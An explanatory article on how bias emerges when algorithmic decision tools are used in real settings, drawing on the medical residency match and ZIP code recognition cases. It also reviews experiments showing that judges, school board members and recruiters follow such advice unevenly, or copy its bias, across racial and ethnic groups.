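# Bias that emerges after an AI system is deployed

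## What it means for bias to emerge in use

Emergent bias arises only when real people use a computer system in a real setting, usually some time after its designers have finished their work. Batya Friedman, an information scientist, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, set out the idea in *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996, well before machine learning reached most banks, courts and hospitals. Today software ranks job applicants, estimates whether borrowers will repay, scores defendants' risk of reoffending and picks out patients for extra care. In many of these settings, a person reads the output and decides what to do. Developers often check such systems for unfairness before release, but a system that passes can still produce unfair results. This is because the checks look at the software's output, while the results also depend on who uses the system, on whom, and for what.

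### From prediction to decision

Suppose a bank uses a model to help with loan applications. The model uses what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, to predict the chance that the applicant will fail to repay, say 12%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) gives the usual notation. The known facts about a person form a list of features, x. The outcome the bank cares about, Y, lies in the future, so the model estimates it as Ŷ = f(x). A rule then turns the estimate into an action. The simplest rule is a threshold, with one action for estimates above it and another for those below. With a threshold of 10%, the bank would refuse this applicant.

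That advised refusal is a recommendation. It is not yet a decision, because a loan officer still has to read it and may override it. Baumann's simplified scheme runs straight from the rule to the decision, as a good deal of the technical literature does. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, leave room for the person. In their account a function h produces the final decision d from the model's output and from z, which stands for information that lies outside the model:

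d = h(f(x), z)

If the loan officer copies the recommendation, h adds nothing and the model's output determines the decision. h is far more complicated for a judge who weighs a risk score against a lawyer's plea, the defendant's manner and a memory of similar cases, and nobody has written that function down.

Before release, developers typically compare groups on selection rates and error rates. A selection rate is the share of a group for whom the system recommends the favorable action. If the model recommends a loan for 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women, the selection rates differ by 15 percentage points; a criterion called demographic parity requires them to be equal. Among people who repaid their loans, the error rate is the share the model would have refused; among those who did not, it is the share the model would have approved. A gap between groups in any of these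 rates is a disparity, which may or may not be unfair. The men in the example might have higher incomes on average, and people disagree about whether that would excuse the gap.

The measures can also conflict. Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, describe the best-known dispute. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the tool was about equally accurate for both. Both claims can be true, because a tool can be wrong equally often about two groups while overestimating the risk for one and underestimating it for the other. The dispute was only about the scores, not about what judges did after reading them.

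That omission is typical of these tests. A tester runs the model on records of past cases and tabulates its recommendations by group. In doing so, the tester assumes that the people in the records resemble those the system will be used on, that users will use the output as the designers intended, and that neither of these will change. The tester also treats the recommendation as if it were the decision. Suresh and Guttag point out that developers often build and evaluate a system as though it were fully autonomous, when in practice institutions and human decision-makers stand between its output and any effect. The test cannot show, for example, whether loan officers follow recommended refusals more readily for one group than for another.

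### Systematic and unfair

Friedman and Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favor of others. They say a system discriminates unfairly when it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". Their running example is an automated credit adviser. It can fairly turn down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, because payment history bears on credit, but it discriminates unfairly if it gives low ratings to people with ethnic surnames, since a surname is irrelevant to credit.

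Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a system is biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. Suppose a random glitch corrupts the record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname. The applicant suffers an injustice, but the system is prone to error rather than biased, because a second glitch would be no more likely to hit the same person or others of the same ethnicity. A fault can also be systematic without unfairly singling anyone out. Friedman and Nissenbaum mention the Patriot missile batteries of the 1991 Gulf War, whose aim grew worse the longer they ran because of a timing error in the software. People died as a result, but the error was not bias under this definition.

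Some researchers use "bias" in a neutral sense instead. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) defines it as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard", which is the sense in which a coin can be biased. Under this definition, many biases in AI systems are harmless or even useful, and whether a given asymmetry is inaccurate, unfair or a breach of sound reasoning is a separate question. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) likewise holds that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or a reference standard. A neutral term is useful in statistics, but the 1996 definition is more convenient for harms that come about in use, because "disparity" is already a neutral term and "bias" can then keep its moral sense.

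Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by where they come from. Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and institutions that predate the system, and it usually enters unintentionally, as when a lender's old prejudices shape the records a model learns from. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers turn a human matter into code. For example, if a database of possible organ recipients fills several screens, doctors may favor the people on the first screen.

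Emergent bias arises when a system is used, and it has two main causes. One is new knowledge that the system's design cannot incorporate, as when a medical program keeps recommending a treatment after research has found a better one for some patients. The other is a mismatch between the users the designers expected and the actual users, who may differ in expertise, abilities or values. Simon and colleagues cite critics who say that research on fairness in machine learning has concentrated on preexisting bias and tended to ignore technical and emergent bias.

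### The medical match

Friedman and Nissenbaum's best real case is the central clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program, through which new medical graduates in the United States get their first hospital jobs. It does not involve machine learning. *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (Roth, 1984) describes its origins. Hospitals had competed for interns by making offers earlier and earlier, until by 1944 they were appointing students two years before the job began. Medical schools stopped this by withholding transcripts, but students then held on to offers while they waited for better ones. By 1949 the American Hospital Association was objecting that twelve hours was too long to give students to decide. From the 1951–52 season, students and hospitals sent ranked lists of each other to a central office, which computed the assignments.

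For single applicants this worked well. The procedure produced a stable matching, in which no student and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Participation was voluntary, but over 95% of eligible students and hospitals took part in the first years. The rate stayed about that high until the early 1970s, then began to fall, partly because of married couples.

Married graduates who wanted jobs in the same area had to name one of them the "leading member". The program placed the leading member first, as if that person were single. It then removed every job that was too far away from the partner's list and placed the partner in the best remaining one. Suppose a couple's first choice is a pair of good jobs in Boston and their second choice is a pair of good jobs in New York. The leading member gets the good job in Boston, but the partner's preferred Boston hospital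 is full, so the partner gets a Boston job near the bottom of the list. Two New York hospitals might have been glad to take them both, and the couple would much rather have gone there. The program could not find that arrangement because couples had no way to rank pairs of jobs.

A rule like this does little harm while few applicants are couples. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) reports that women made up 8% of US medical graduates in 1967–68, 21% ten years later and 49% by 2008–09. As more women graduated, more graduates were married to each other, and from the 1970s many of those couples looked for jobs outside the match. This seems to be bias and not just inconvenience, because the disadvantage fell on the same kind of applicant every year and came from an assumption about households (one career each) that had no bearing on who would make a good doctor.

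The 1983 match partly fixed the problem by letting couples rank pairs of jobs. Roth had shown that when couples are in the market, a stable matching may not exist, whatever the procedure. In the fall of 1995, the program's board commissioned a new algorithm, this time because many students believed the match did not serve their interests, according to Roth and Peranson. When Roth and Peranson ran several algorithms on the real preference lists from 1993 to 1995, every algorithm found a stable matching.

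Kojima and colleagues explain the difference between theory and practice by showing that a stable matching very probably exists in a large market with few couples and short preference lists. They simulated markets with at least 2,000 positions and as many couples as the square root of the number of positions (about 45 for 2,000), and a stable matching existed at least 96% of the time. In the medical match, couples made up on average 4.4% of applicants between 1992 and 2009. The repaired rule therefore also depends on who takes part, and it could in principle work less well again with a very different population of graduates.

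### A program for experts in other hands

Bias can also emerge when a system's users differ from the people its designers worked among, as the British Nationality Act program shows. In the 1980s a research team in London translated the 1981 Act into logical rules, so that a computer could work out from facts about a person whether the Act made them a British citizen. The program had preexisting bias because it followed the Act, under which a child born outside marriage could not then take citizenship from the father. Friedman and Nissenbaum also saw a problem in experts building the program among experts when people without legal training were likely to end up using it.

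These two kinds of user interpret the same answer differently. A nationality lawyer who reads that a client does not qualify knows which facts are open to argument and where officials have discretion, and looks for both. A lay adviser may take the answer as final. Applicants who cannot reach a lawyer then lose out, although the program applies the same rules to everyone. This is a persuasive account of a mechanism, but it is weaker evidence than the medical match because Friedman and Nissenbaum were reasoning about probable use and had no count of applicants whom the program had harmed.

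### Deployment bias and distribution shift

Two newer terms overlap with emergent bias, and writers sometimes use them interchangeably with it. Suresh and Guttag use one of these terms, deployment bias, for a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. Their example is risk assessment tools, which developers design to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but which courts have also used to help decide how long a sentence should be.

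*ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, defines deployment bias in nearly the same words but adds that it often involves a shift from assistive to autonomous use. Suresh and Guttag worry mostly about the reverse, where developers test a system as if it ran alone but it ends up advising a person, so the term now covers shifts in both directions.

In statistics, distribution shift means that the data a model receives in use differ from the data on which developers built and tested it. Suresh and Guttag distinguish the development population from the use population. They point out that data representative of Boston may not represent Indianapolis, and that thirty-year-old data from Boston will probably not represent the people who live there today.

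In the medical match, the population shifted, but the clearinghouse kept using the program for its intended purpose, so this was not deployment bias. The Nationality Act program is closer to the opposite case, because the applicants and the law could stay as the designers expected and the problem would come from who used the program. Neither newer term requires that anyone be unfairly disadvantaged. A shift that makes a model somewhat worse for everybody is a problem of accuracy, and a court can misuse a score in a way that harms defendants of every group alike. Emergent bias requires a systematic and unfair disadvantage that results from use in a real setting.

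### Reading ZIP Codes

In the lecture *Unfit for intended use*, Wagstaff (2025) applies the 1996 term to machine learning with a small example. For decades, researchers have tested digit-reading models on MNIST, a standard collection of images of single handwritten digits. A postal service might use such a model to read five-digit US ZIP Codes. To test this, Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, drew 10,000 valid ZIP Codes and assembled each one from digits in a single person's handwriting. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, misread 7.0% of the codes, and a neural network misread 3.0%.

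The network is the obvious choice based on those averages. Wagstaff then grouped the errors by the first two digits of the code, which identify a region. In the region covering Colorado and Wyoming, the network's error rate was 5 percentage points higher than the older model's. In Puerto Rico, the older model's error rate was 13%, which was 11 points higher than the network's.

Location affects the model's accuracy here only through the digits in each ZIP Code. Wagstaff assigned writers to codes at random, so Puerto Rico did not have worse handwriting. But all its codes begin with 00, and a model that often misreads particular digits will make more errors for places whose codes contain them. The most common digits in ZIP Codes are 0, 3, 4 and 5, while the most common in the standard MNIST test are 1, 2, 7 and 9. The MNIST test could not have revealed a regional gap, because it uses single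 digits, which do not belong to any region.

The exact gaps are uncertain because ten thousand codes spread over nearly a hundred sectors leaves only about a hundred codes in each. A gap of 5 points may therefore reflect about five misread codes, and chance alone will produce some large differences between sectors. Wagstaff also counts any difference in performance between subgroups as bias, a looser standard than Friedman and Nissenbaum's. In this experiment, no postal service ran the models on real mail. If one did, and the same towns kept losing letters because of the digits in their codes, the disparity would also be bias by the stricter standard.

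The lecture's second example comes from medicine. In *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, Salmani and Lewis trained the same neural network in two ways to recognize Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from 200 people. They trained one version on a large collection of general images before adapting it to the scans, and the other on the scans alone. The adapted version was slightly more accurate overall, at 92.3% compared with 91.7%, but its accuracy varied more between groups. The gap between the age groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was 5.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the other version, and the gap between the sexes was 0.95 points, compared with 0.34.

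Wagstaff lists this as emergent bias, but that is debatable because Salmani and Lewis found the gaps in the laboratory, before any clinic had used the model. Friedman and Nissenbaum also place algorithms that come from a different context under technical bias. The result still supports the more general warning that an improvement in average performance can hide wider gaps.

### Does the bias belong to the system?

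These cases all lean on a claim about where bias is. It helps to take the claim in steps.

1. Bias is a systematic and unfair disadvantage to people.
2. People suffer such a disadvantage through what happens to them, such as a refused loan or a job in the wrong city. A score that nobody acts on disadvantages no one.
3. What happens to them depends on the system's output together with its setting: the people whom it sorts, the people who read its output, and the purpose for which they use it.
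4. The setting can change while the program stays exactly the same, and such a change can turn an acceptable pattern of outcomes into an unfair one.

If all four hold, one has to examine a system in use, not just its program, to determine whether it is free of bias.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, and the main evidence for that step is the medical match, which a skeptic can read differently. The skeptic could say that the leading-member rule was always biased against couples, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and that it merely harmed more couples in the 1970s because there were more of them. This objection has some merit. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition covers individuals as well as groups, so the few couples subject to the rule early on had as good a complaint as the many who came later.

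But if a mere tendency counts as bias, as the skeptic's reading implies, then almost every system is biased, because almost any program would disadvantage some conceivable population. A form in English disadvantages people who read only Finnish, whether or not any of them will ever see it. The word "bias" then no longer helps anyone choose between systems. To pick out the tendencies that matter, one has to say who is likely to use the system and on whom, which requires considering the setting.

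The four steps show that examining a model is not enough, but models can still have defects of their own. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes bias as an emergent property of human-machine systems "rather than a defect of individual ...". Baumann recounts the case of a widely used American health algorithm that took the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for medical need, and so directed less support to Black patients. An analyst with the model and its data could find that fault without watching a nurse use it.

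### Was it only a failure of testing?

A developer might accept all this and still object to the word "emergent", on the grounds that a problem somebody could have foreseen is a failure of testing, and that saying the bias emerged lets the people responsible off too lightly. Wagstaff's lecture supports this objection, because it aims to show how to detect emergent bias before deployment, by deciding which groups and which kinds of error matter for the intended use and measuring those instead of overall accuracy. Suresh and Guttag would classify skipping this step as evaluation bias, their term for test data or measures that do not fit the use.

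The objection holds fully for the ZIP Codes, because the list of valid codes and the images of digits were both available to anyone who thought to combine them.

The medical match is harder to judge. A few women were already graduating in 1951, and a thoughtful designer could have asked what would happen if two graduates married. Foreseeing how many would do so by 1980 would have been more difficult. The objection is weakest where the cause of the bias does not yet exist at the time of testing and so cannot appear in past records, such as a future medical finding or habits that loan officers will form only after months with a tool.

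The objection also confuses where a bias arises with whether someone acted as they should have. "Emergent" describes only where the bias arises, so an emergent bias can still be one that someone should have foreseen.

Friedman and Nissenbaum still hold designers responsible for emergent bias. They ask designers to anticipate the probable contexts of use and design for them. Wagstaff's regional error rates are one way to do this. Where designers cannot design for a wider range of uses, Friedman and Nissenbaum ask them to state the limits plainly where users will see them. For example, a program that only experts can use safely should display a notice saying so on one of its opening screens. Such a notice takes little effort to add, but it relies on a lay adviser with a queue of clients to read it and stop using the program.

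Finally, they ask those in charge of a system to act when bias emerges anyway. They cite the medical match as a good example because its managers changed the rule, though they did so in 1983, years after couples had begun to leave. The managers had an advantage that a bank or a court may lack. Unhappy couples could leave the match and find jobs on their own, and the managers could see participation falling. An applicant whom a loan officer turns down on a model's advice usually leaves no such sign.

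## Selective adherence: following advice more for some people than for others

Selective adherence means following advice more often when it matches what one already believes about the person or group concerned. A loan officer who thinks young men are unreliable might immediately accept a model's advice to refuse a young man, but look for reasons to override the same advice about a middle-aged woman. Even if the model treated the two applicants alike, the officer's decisions would put the young man at a disadvantage.

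### How an even-handed tool can produce a gap

Consider a tool that advises judges whether to release or detain defendants who are awaiting trial. Let r be the share of a group for whom the tool recommends release. Let a be the adherence rate for "release" recommendations, and b the adherence rate for "detain" recommendations. Judges release some defendants because they accept the tool's advice to do so (r × a), and others although the tool advised detention ((1 − r) × (1 − b)). Adding these together gives

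release rate = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

Suppose the tool recommends release for 70% of group A and 70% of group B, which satisfies demographic parity. Judges, however, follow "release" recommendations more often for group A and "detain" recommendations more often for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release (r) | 70% | 70% |
| Judges follow "release" (a) | 90% | 75% |
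| Judges follow "detain" (b) | 80% | 95% |
| Released on the tool's advice | 63% | 52.5% |
| Released against the tool's advice | 6% | 1.5% |
| Released in total | 69% | 54% |

The tool recommended release at the same rate for both groups, but after the judges' decisions, group A's release rate was 15 percentage points higher than group B's. Most of this gap (10.5 points) arose because judges rejected "release" recommendations more often for group B. The other 4.5 points arose because judges released some group A defendants against the tool's advice.

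A court that looked only at how often judges override the tool could miss selective adherence. Suppose the tool recommends release for half of each group. Judges follow 90% of "release" and 80% of "detain" recommendations for group A, but 80% of "release" and 90% of "detain" recommendations for group B. They then follow 85% of all recommendations for both groups, but they release 55% of group A and 45% of group B. To detect the gap, the court has to compare adherence separately for each kind of recommendation.

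The formula also covers the opposite case, in which the tool favors one group but judges follow its advice equally for both, so that a and b are the same for each group. The gap in release rates then equals the gap in r multiplied by (a + b − 1). With a at 90% and b at 80%, that factor is 0.7, so a 10-point gap in the recommendations becomes a 7-point gap in the decisions. If judges followed every recommendation, the full 10-point gap would carry over. Users can therefore add a gap of their own or carry over the tool's, and experiments have found some evidence of both.

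### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and justified overrides

People show automation bias when they defer to an automated system despite contrary evidence, regardless of whom the case is about. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) describe two forms: errors of omission, in which people fail to notice that a system has gone wrong, and errors of commission, in which they follow it without considering information that contradicts it.

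Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to tolerate an algorithm's mistakes less readily than another person's. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people who have seen an algorithm err become more averse to it even when it outperforms humans overall. Neither tendency creates an adherence gap if it raises or lowers adherence equally for all groups.

Some overrides are correct. A judge may know that a defendant has just found a job and a place to live, which the tool's data do not include. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews research on whether people can tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. In this literature, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

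von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme that makes these terms measurable. It compares a user's first judgment, the advice and the final decision with the right answer. If the user was right and the advice wrong, a user who stands firm shows "correct self-reliance", which is a justified override, while one who gives way has over-relied. If the user was wrong and the advice right, it is better to give way. Cases where the user and the advice agreed from the start do not count, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

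A judge who follows 90% of "release" recommendations may have found them persuasive or may have meant to release those defendants anyway, so the adherence rate alone doesn't show how much the advice influenced the judge. A gap in adherence between groups is also not enough to show selective adherence. If the tool made more mistakes about group B, careful judges would rightly override it more often for that group. Experimenters can address both problems by giving participants cases that are identical except for the person's group, and by comparing people who receive advice with people who do not.

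### Why people might follow selectively

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, propose two causes. The first is motivated reasoning, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits one's existing beliefs and to dispute information that does not. Researchers in public administration had already found this in how officials and citizens read performance figures, and the two expected people to treat an algorithm's score the same way. People would see a low score as confirmation if it belonged to someone from a group with a bad reputation, but as an anomaly to explain if it belonged to someone else.

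The other proposed cause is the "moral buffer", a term from research on automation. A person who acts on a machine's advice may feel less responsible for the result because the machine seems to be in charge. This was originally a reason to expect people to defer to machines in general, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it could also encourage prejudice, because officials can use a neutral-looking number as a respectable reason to do what they were already inclined to do.

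Motivated reasoning should affect how people treat a consultant's report as much as an algorithm's score, but if the moral buffer matters, selective adherence should be stronger when the advice comes from a machine. Testing these predictions requires an experiment that varies both the source of the advice and the group of the person the advice is about.

### The teacher-contract experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran such experiments in the Netherlands. Each participant acted as a board member of a high school and chose which of three new teachers would lose their job after a trial year. For each teacher, the participant saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher who scored 4 never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to disregard the personnel officer's opinion to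 act on the lowest score. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate. Half of them read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it, and half read that consultants had.

The first experiment, in February 2020, tested only for automation bias. Its 605 participants were members of the public, which suited the task because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. Of those who thought the score came from an algorithm, 11.5% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 11.9% of those who thought it came from consultants. In both groups, about four in five people instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. The next experiment had similar results. Across both experiments, 11.1% of the algorithm group and 10.5% of the consultant group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

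This is fairly good evidence against the idea that people defer to any number a computer produces. It is weaker evidence about people who have used a reliable system for months or years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that the classic findings of automation bias come from fields such as aviation, where people use dependable automation every day. Their own participants made one decision with a tool they had never seen before.

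The second experiment, in March 2020, had 904 participants and added a test of selective adherence. The teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname for about half of the participants and was called El Amrani for the rest. El Amrani is a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, whom other Dutch people often stereotype negatively. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one.

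That difference amounts to about a dozen people. It is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, and then only narrowly (p = 0.042, against 0.083 in a two-sided test). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered the direction of the effect in advance, which justifies the one-sided test.

The result is weaker still as evidence about algorithms. When participants thought that consultants had produced the score, 12.9% dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 6.2% dismissed the one with the Dutch name. When they thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from the people who received human advice. The difference between the two conditions could be due to chance, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice. The data are consistent with that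 conclusion, but also with no effect for algorithmic advice. They don't support the moral buffer, which predicts a larger effect with the algorithm.

The design also allows another explanation, because only the teacher with the lowest score ever had the Moroccan name. Some participants may have been more willing to dismiss a teacher called El Amrani whatever her score, which would be ordinary discrimination unrelated to the advice. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to give the Moroccan name to a high-scoring teacher as well, or withhold the scores from some participants. In terms of the release formula, the experiment compares b between groups but not a.

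### The civil servants and the benefits scandal

The third experiment repeated the task with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, and the effect of the name reversed. Among participants of Dutch descent, 5.0% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. The civil servants also followed the score less often when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than when it came from consultants (8.6%).

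Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to select benefit claims for closer checks, based partly on nationality. Officials then investigated those claims by hand, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the selection and the investigations were discriminatory. The authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those with dual nationality, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. After a parliamentary report in December 2020, the government resigned in January 2021, weeks before the experiment. When the survey asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal.

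Some direct evidence supports this explanation, but it concerns trust in algorithms. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, adherence was 6.9% for the algorithm and 8.8% for the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. The distrust therefore seems limited to those who had heard about such systems. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc do not report the same breakdown for the teacher's name.

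The second and third experiments differed in too many other ways to show why the effect of the name reversed. The civil servants in the third were older (55 on average, versus 47), more of them had higher education (71%, versus 49%), and fewer were women. They answered through a panel with links to the government, which may have made them more anxious to appear unprejudiced. The low-scoring teacher always had the best written evaluation in the third experiment, but sometimes had a mixed one in the second.

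Training or professional norms could also matter, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it because other research has found discrimination among well-trained officials. A scandal about ethnic discrimination might change what civil servants believe or only what they are willing to write in a survey, and their answers would be the same in either case. A new sample of the general public in February 2021 would have helped separate the scandal's effect from that of training or norms, since the public had followed the scandal too.

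If the scandal was the cause, selective adherence may depend on public attention and may return when that attention fades. If the cause was the sample or the panel, the second experiment may provide little evidence about officials. Either way, the three experiments together only weakly support the claim that people follow algorithms selectively.

### Earlier experiments with risk scores

The idea builds on Green and Chen's earlier work on criminal justice. In June 2018 they recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score from a model that Green and Chen had built. The model used age, type of offense, and records of past arrests, convictions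 and missed court dates. It did not use race, although the profiles stated each defendant's race.

Because both groups judged the same 500 defendants, Green and Chen could measure how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (t − c) / (s − c)

Here s is the score, c is the average estimate of people who did not see it, and t is the average estimate of people who did. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see the score say 44%. The influence is then 14/20, or 0.7. A value of 0 would mean people ignored the score, and 1 would mean they adopted it.

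When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, or 25.9% higher for Black defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both (0.61 and 0.60). Participants were thus more willing to raise their estimates for Black defendants than for white ones. Green and Chen call such patterns "disparate interactions".

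The effect was small in percentage points. Scores that raised people's estimates did so by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, while scores that lowered them did so by 14 points for both. Seeing the score made people more accurate about both groups, but they were still less accurate than the score alone.

Green and Chen also found that participants went above the score in 30.0% of judgments about Black defendants and 22.0% of judgments about white defendants, and went below it more often for white defendants. These departures seem hard to justify, because apart from race and gender, the profiles contained nothing that the model had not already used, and the departures tended to make predictions worse.

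When Green and Chen took a defendant's record into account, race had no significant association with these departures. Participants went above the score for defendants with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and Black defendants in the data had more of these on average. A participant who saw a score of 60% and a long record might double-count the record, raising the estimate because of it when it had already helped raise the score. Double-counting disadvantages Black defendants even when participants pay no attention to race, and a warning about racial prejudice might do little to stop it. However, race was directly associated with the score's influence, so double-counting does not explain everything.

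Other experiments from the period gave less clear results. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts Green and Chen's result with one by Dressel and Farid, who compared people's predictions of reoffending with an algorithm's and found that race did not affect people's judgments. But Green and Chen found the same pattern again with 1,156 new participants in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). When the score was higher than unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. This replication makes their finding stronger evidence than the Dutch result, at least for members of the public who estimate risk on a screen.

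### When people mirror a biased model

A larger, more recent hiring experiment found something quite different. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Independent raters had judged these four candidates' work histories to be about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any round in which a participant chose that person. In every remaining round, the participant had chosen either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or one White candidate and two non-White candidates.

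In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system but that Wilson and colleagues had set themselves. Some favored neither group. Others moderately favored one group, either at rates taken from tests of real language models or at the same rates with the groups swapped. In the severe conditions, the system recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The results below are for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

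| Share of AI recommendations that favored White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| 100% | 90% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 0% | 9% |

People copied the moderate preferences almost exactly but went against the severe ones in about a tenth of cases. They followed the system about equally whether or not its preference fitted common stereotypes. For high-status jobs, participants' choices fell short of the system's preference by 10 points when it recommended only White candidates and by 9 points when it recommended only non-White candidates. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, the gap was 14 points when the advice matched the stereotype and 15 when it went against it. If people had followed selectively, the gap would have been much smaller when the advice matched the stereotype.

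In the formula, a and b were both high and nearly equal across groups, so people's decisions had nearly the same gap as the system's. People who had favored neither race when working alone made racially lopsided choices with the system. This can be worse for an applicant than selective adherence, because only the model's own bias limits the size of the gap.

The experiment may exaggerate how readily people do this. Participants had to fill three places from four equally good candidates, so they had no strong reason to prefer any particular choice and could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. A recruiter with one clearly better candidate might resist the recommendation more. But real recruiters often have many similar résumés and little time, and a tie-breaker that always favors the same group would still be unfair.

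### Wholesale or selective?

These results suggest that people follow advice wholesale when they have little other information. In the résumé task, the candidates were hard to tell apart and the advice was a simple yes or no. In the teacher task, a written evaluation pointed clearly to someone else, and about nine in ten people rejected the score. Green and Chen's participants were in between. They could move part of the way toward a score, and on average they moved about 60% of the way, so they had room to move further for some defendants than for others. Selective adherence requires that room, because the adherence rates for two groups cannot differ by much if people follow nearly all advice or nearly none.

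This explanation is plausible but untested. The experiments also differed in country, year, type of decision and type of tool, and nobody has yet varied only the strength of the other evidence.

The effort of correcting an AI system can also affect how often people accept its errors. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic traits did, with skeptics catching more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The task involved no social groups, so the study is evidence about automation bias rather than selective adherence. But an office that makes its staff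 justify every override in writing also adds extra work, and it could expect fewer overrides, including warranted ones.

Some people appear to be selective in the opposite way, resisting advice that matches a stereotype. Among participants who told Wilson and colleagues that the recommendations had been "not important" to them, severe recommendations that fitted racial stereotypes shifted choices by 4% on average, while equally severe recommendations that went against the stereotypes shifted them by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice and discount a familiar kind of bias but miss one they do not expect. The Dutch civil servants may have done something similar when they spared the teacher with the Moroccan name. However, the analysis by Wilson and colleagues was exploratory and relied on what participants said afterwards about their own decisions.

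If that reading is right, human review works best against biases people already know about. A model can also acquire preferences that match no common stereotype, and reviewers would probably pass these on.

### Remedies at the moment of decision

One remedy is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the advice. In their second experiment, Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting the risk score, and this one did best. Participants estimated each defendant's risk, then saw the score and estimated again. Compared with simply showing the score, this cut the racial gap in the score's influence by 81.5%, from 0.38 to 0.07, and the racial gap in departures from the score by 73.9%, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6. Accuracy improved slightly.

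The first of those reductions may be overstated. In this condition, Green and Chen measured influence against each participant's own first estimate, but in the others they measured it against the average estimate of people who never saw a score. If a participant's first estimate was already too high for Black defendants, this measure would miss it. The gap in departures shrank by nearly as much, and it avoids this problem because it is based on the difference between final estimates and the score. The remedy therefore seems to work, at least for lay people in a short online task. However, it takes more time, and busy officials might start entering careless first estimates.

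Green and Chen gave some participants an explanation of the score, showing which features had raised or lowered it, partly to discourage double-counting. These participants were no more accurate than those who saw only the score, and they still adjusted it upward for Black defendants and downward for white ones.

Telling participants after each case what the defendant had done lowered their accuracy almost to that of people who had no score, and widened the racial gap in departures to 4.1 points. One reason seems to be that each outcome was a yes or no, which led participants to make extreme predictions, such as a risk of 0%. Real officials would rarely get such quick feedback, but the result suggests that more information does not always help.

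The wider literature is similarly mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. They found that the remedies tested had positive effects in seven experiments, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. These figures describe how well people used the advice overall, so a remedy that raised accuracy could still leave an adherence gap.

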